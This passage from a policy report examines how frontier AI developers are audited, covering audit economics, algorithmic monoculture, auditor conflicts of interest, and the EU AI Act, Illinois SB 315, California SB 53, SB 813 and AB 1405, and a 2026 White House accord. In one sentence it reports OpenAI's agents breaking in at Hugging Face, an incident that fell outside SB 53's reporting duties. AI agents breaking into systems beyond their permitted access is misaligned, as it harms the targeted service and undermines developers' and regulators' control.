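Concentration makes an audit cheap for each person it protects. Suppose that a thorough audit of a frontier model costs $10 million and the model has 100 million users. That is ten cents a user. Auditing 500 college models separately at $50,000 each would cost $25 million, or $5 a student if the average college has 10,000 students. (These figures, and those in the next example, are invented.)

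A customer who paid for an audit would be paying on behalf of all the others. A company that spends $20,000 a year on a model will not spend $10 million to check it. It could threaten to leave unless the developer pays for the audit, but one customer's threat is weak. Suppose a vendor earns $100 million a year from 500 colleges, and admitting auditors would cost it $2 million a year. Each college pays $200,000 a year, so the vendor does better to refuse unless more than ten would leave. A developer that earns $20 billion from a million business customers, and would have to spend $50 million on auditors, does better to refuse unless more than 2,500 would leave.

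Customers could bargain together, but the universities that Kelso and colleagues studied found that vendors try to prevent this. Customers also need an acceptable alternative. If none of the few leading developers admits auditors on good terms, a dissatisfied company has to accept those terms, use a weaker model or do without.

A government that buys for its hospitals or its army is in a better position to insist on access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to have explicit cover. An insurer that must pay for a failure has good reason to ask for an audit first, and it can charge more or refuse cover if the developer says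 no.

Developers can also reach agreement more easily when there are few of them. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026 on a single day, which would have been very hard for 500 colleges and their vendors.

### When many institutions share a fault

Suppose a creditworthy person applies to three lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 10 percent of such applicants. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three use the same model with the same cutoff, the chance is one in ten. Among 10,000 creditworthy applicants, all three lenders would refuse 10 people in the first case and 1,000 in the second, although each lender's error rate is the same in both.

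Economists and computer scientists call such dependence on one model "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that it can do harm even when the shared model is the best one available. They considered firms competing to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm may do better by switching to the more accurate algorithm, yet the firms together can end up with worse employees than if they had judged independently, because the second firm now ranks candidates the same way as the first.

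Real institutions seldom share everything. Upstart's banks set different maximum rates, and two banks that use the same frontier model may give it different instructions. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Results were mixed when developers adapted models from one general-purpose model, and depended a good deal on how they did so. So the chance of being refused by all three banks that share a frontier model is probably between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

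An auditor hired by one bank cannot measure how many applicants every lender refuses, because the bank's records show only its own decisions. Somebody has to follow the same applicants from one lender to the next, and only a regulator, or a vendor that serves all the lenders, is likely to have the records for that.

### Auditors who depend on a few clients

Concentration also affects the auditor. If only five developers need frontier audits and an audit firm works for all of them equally, each developer provides a fifth of the firm's income from this work.

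Financial auditing suggests that even a much smaller share can be a problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's true condition until shortly before its collapse in 2001. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made the partners in charge of an audit rotate after five years, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The act also created a public board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposed overseer of AI auditors on this board.

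More auditors would not solve the problem by themselves. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default. An agency that fears losing a client to a rival has less reason to be strict.

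Brundage and colleagues want many more AI auditors quickly, but this could weaken auditors' bargaining position. While few evaluators are good enough, a developer that wants a respected name on its report has to accept some of that evaluator's conditions. Once there are dozens, the developer can look for the least demanding one. Besides standard terms, Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways of paying auditors. The trial of environmental auditors described earlier supports paying them from a common pool, which should be fairly simple to run with so few developers.

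### What the law compels

Most of the new rules on frontier AI require a developer to publish or report something. Fewer give an outsider the right to look.

| Rule | Dates | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Access to the model and records, for the European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions, by companies that choose to sign |
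| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published plans and reports |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published plans and reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company disclosures from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly audit with access to records |
| California SB 813 | In force from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing from developers |
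| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Registration of auditors |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nothing; it is a promise |

The European Commission has the strongest power to insist on access. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose these fines for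 only four months, so developers had little experience of how it would use that power.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to bring in independent evaluators for its riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it remained subject to the Act without having committed to the outside evaluation in the code.

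California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. According to DLA Piper (2026), both are very similar to the Illinois law, except that Illinois also requires an audit. All three laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and reports on their models, and to tell state officials about their risk assessments and serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but that it was removed during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

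The first big test of SB 53 exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under SB 53 because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, a "critical safety incident" must involve such things as death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Because the law relies on reports, the public learns little through it about events that do not meet this definition.

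### The Illinois audit, term by term

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 100 times the computing used to train Gemma-3-12B. No audit is due before 2028.

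The six terms of an audit show how the law compares with the Commission's powers and with the White House accord:

| Term | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The Commission | The developer | The developer |
| Payment | The Commission | The developer, whatever the result | No terms reported |
| Access | Documents and the model, including source code | "All materials reasonably necessary" | No terms reported |
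| Duration | One investigation at a time | A new audit every year | No terms reported |
| Publication | No duty to publish the evaluation | A redacted report within 30 days | Reports go to a board committee |
| Remedy | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None outside the company |

Under Illinois law, a developer picks its own auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Anthropic runs with Accenture would count. The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. Every large developer must pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. If the legislature changed the law, the state could collect auditors' fees the same way and pay the auditors itself.

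The right of access is broad, but it is unclear whether "materials" includes the model. The auditor has to see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, which suggests that the legislators were thinking mainly of documents. An auditor could argue that it needs to query the model to check a claim about its safeguards, and the developer could answer that the test records are enough. The Illinois law also does not give anyone the power to decide what is "reasonably necessary", whereas Upstart's contract gave at least part of that decision to the Monitor.

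Employees may know what the documents leave out. The law protects those who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to state or federal officials, to a superior, or to certain colleagues. It does not list the auditor, so an engineer who volunteers information to the auditor would need protection from another source. This seems a serious omission after OpenAI's dispute with former staff over how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

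The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report. It can remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The copy the state gets is also redacted. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters expected officials to have some, but the audit section doesn't give them the right to demand one.

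The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, one of which is to follow its own safety plan. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit also covers the internal controls meant to ensure this. An auditor might find, for example, that a company promised to test every model before staff could use it, but skipped two. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised test was any good. It also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit would therefore not tell a bank whether the model treats Black applicants fairly.

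The auditor can recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them, whereas Upstart had promised to do so. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law rules out private lawsuits. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A developer that refused to have an audit would probably be hurt more by the damage to its reputation than by the fines.

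### California regulates auditors instead

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and develop procedures to suspend or remove those that fail. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly says that nobody has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

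An earlier version of the law gave developers a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. Fewer developers will probably volunteer as a result, but the change is defensible. A developer that could buy protection from lawsuits would have looked for the most lenient certifier, and the injured person would have borne the loss.

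From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. In SB 813, the term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. This rule is wider than the Illinois one and would be more likely to cover a shared business venture. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

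The rule on auditors' employment became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the 12 months before. According to the summary of the final law, the auditor may not seek or accept such a job while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

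Illinois will require audits but will have no register of approved auditors. California will have a register, but audits there will be voluntary. A developer could sensibly meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organization that California has vetted, but the first Illinois audits may begin a year before California's registry has to open.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors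 receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord's structure resembles financial auditing of American companies, but lacks the rules that make such auditing enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, although it says that making the measures law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

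In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assessments calls the outside audits a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month to admit embedded evaluators, so the accord may have changed little for them. It could matter more for the other signatories, if they carry it out.

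A federal law might later replace the Illinois rules in practice. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits, so a voluntary promise is unlikely to qualify.

### What developers object to

Developers' most serious objection is that access threatens secrecy and security. Even query access to a frontier model can help someone learn how to defeat its safeguards, as Goyal and colleagues note. Another worry is that, with few auditors, the same evaluator may work inside two rival companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. To address these concerns, Illinois lets the developer require confidentiality, keep the review on its own premises, and restrict note-taking and copying. These protections are reasonable for model weights or an unreleased design, but applying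 them to everything could make the audit nearly impossible. An auditor can't compare a list of 50 internal projects with months of monitoring records from memory. It would be better to reserve the strictest limits for the few materials that a competitor or thief could use.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. Upstart's entire monitorship had a budget of up to $1.75 million. An audit of a frontier developer would cost more, but even $5 million a year would be 1 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the Illinois audit and far less for the largest. Senior engineers' time and any delay to a release may cost more than the auditor's fee. A yearly compliance check need not delay a release, although a rule requiring an auditor to approve each model beforehand could. None of these American laws contains such a rule.

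The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

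The Chamber is right that auditing standards are undeveloped. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, agree, and they fear that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for frontier AI. This is a better reason to write standards than to wait, because auditors learn which standards they need partly by doing audits. SB 813 makes a start by requiring working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

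An audit of whether a developer keeps its promises can also begin before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's safety, because the auditor uses the developer's own plan as the standard. The auditor can check a promise that outside experts will attack each new model for at least 40 hours before release, but almost any testing would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing. A developer could therefore make the Illinois audit easier to pass by promising less. The state can limit this by comparing the published plans, which is feasible when only a handful of companies have to write one.
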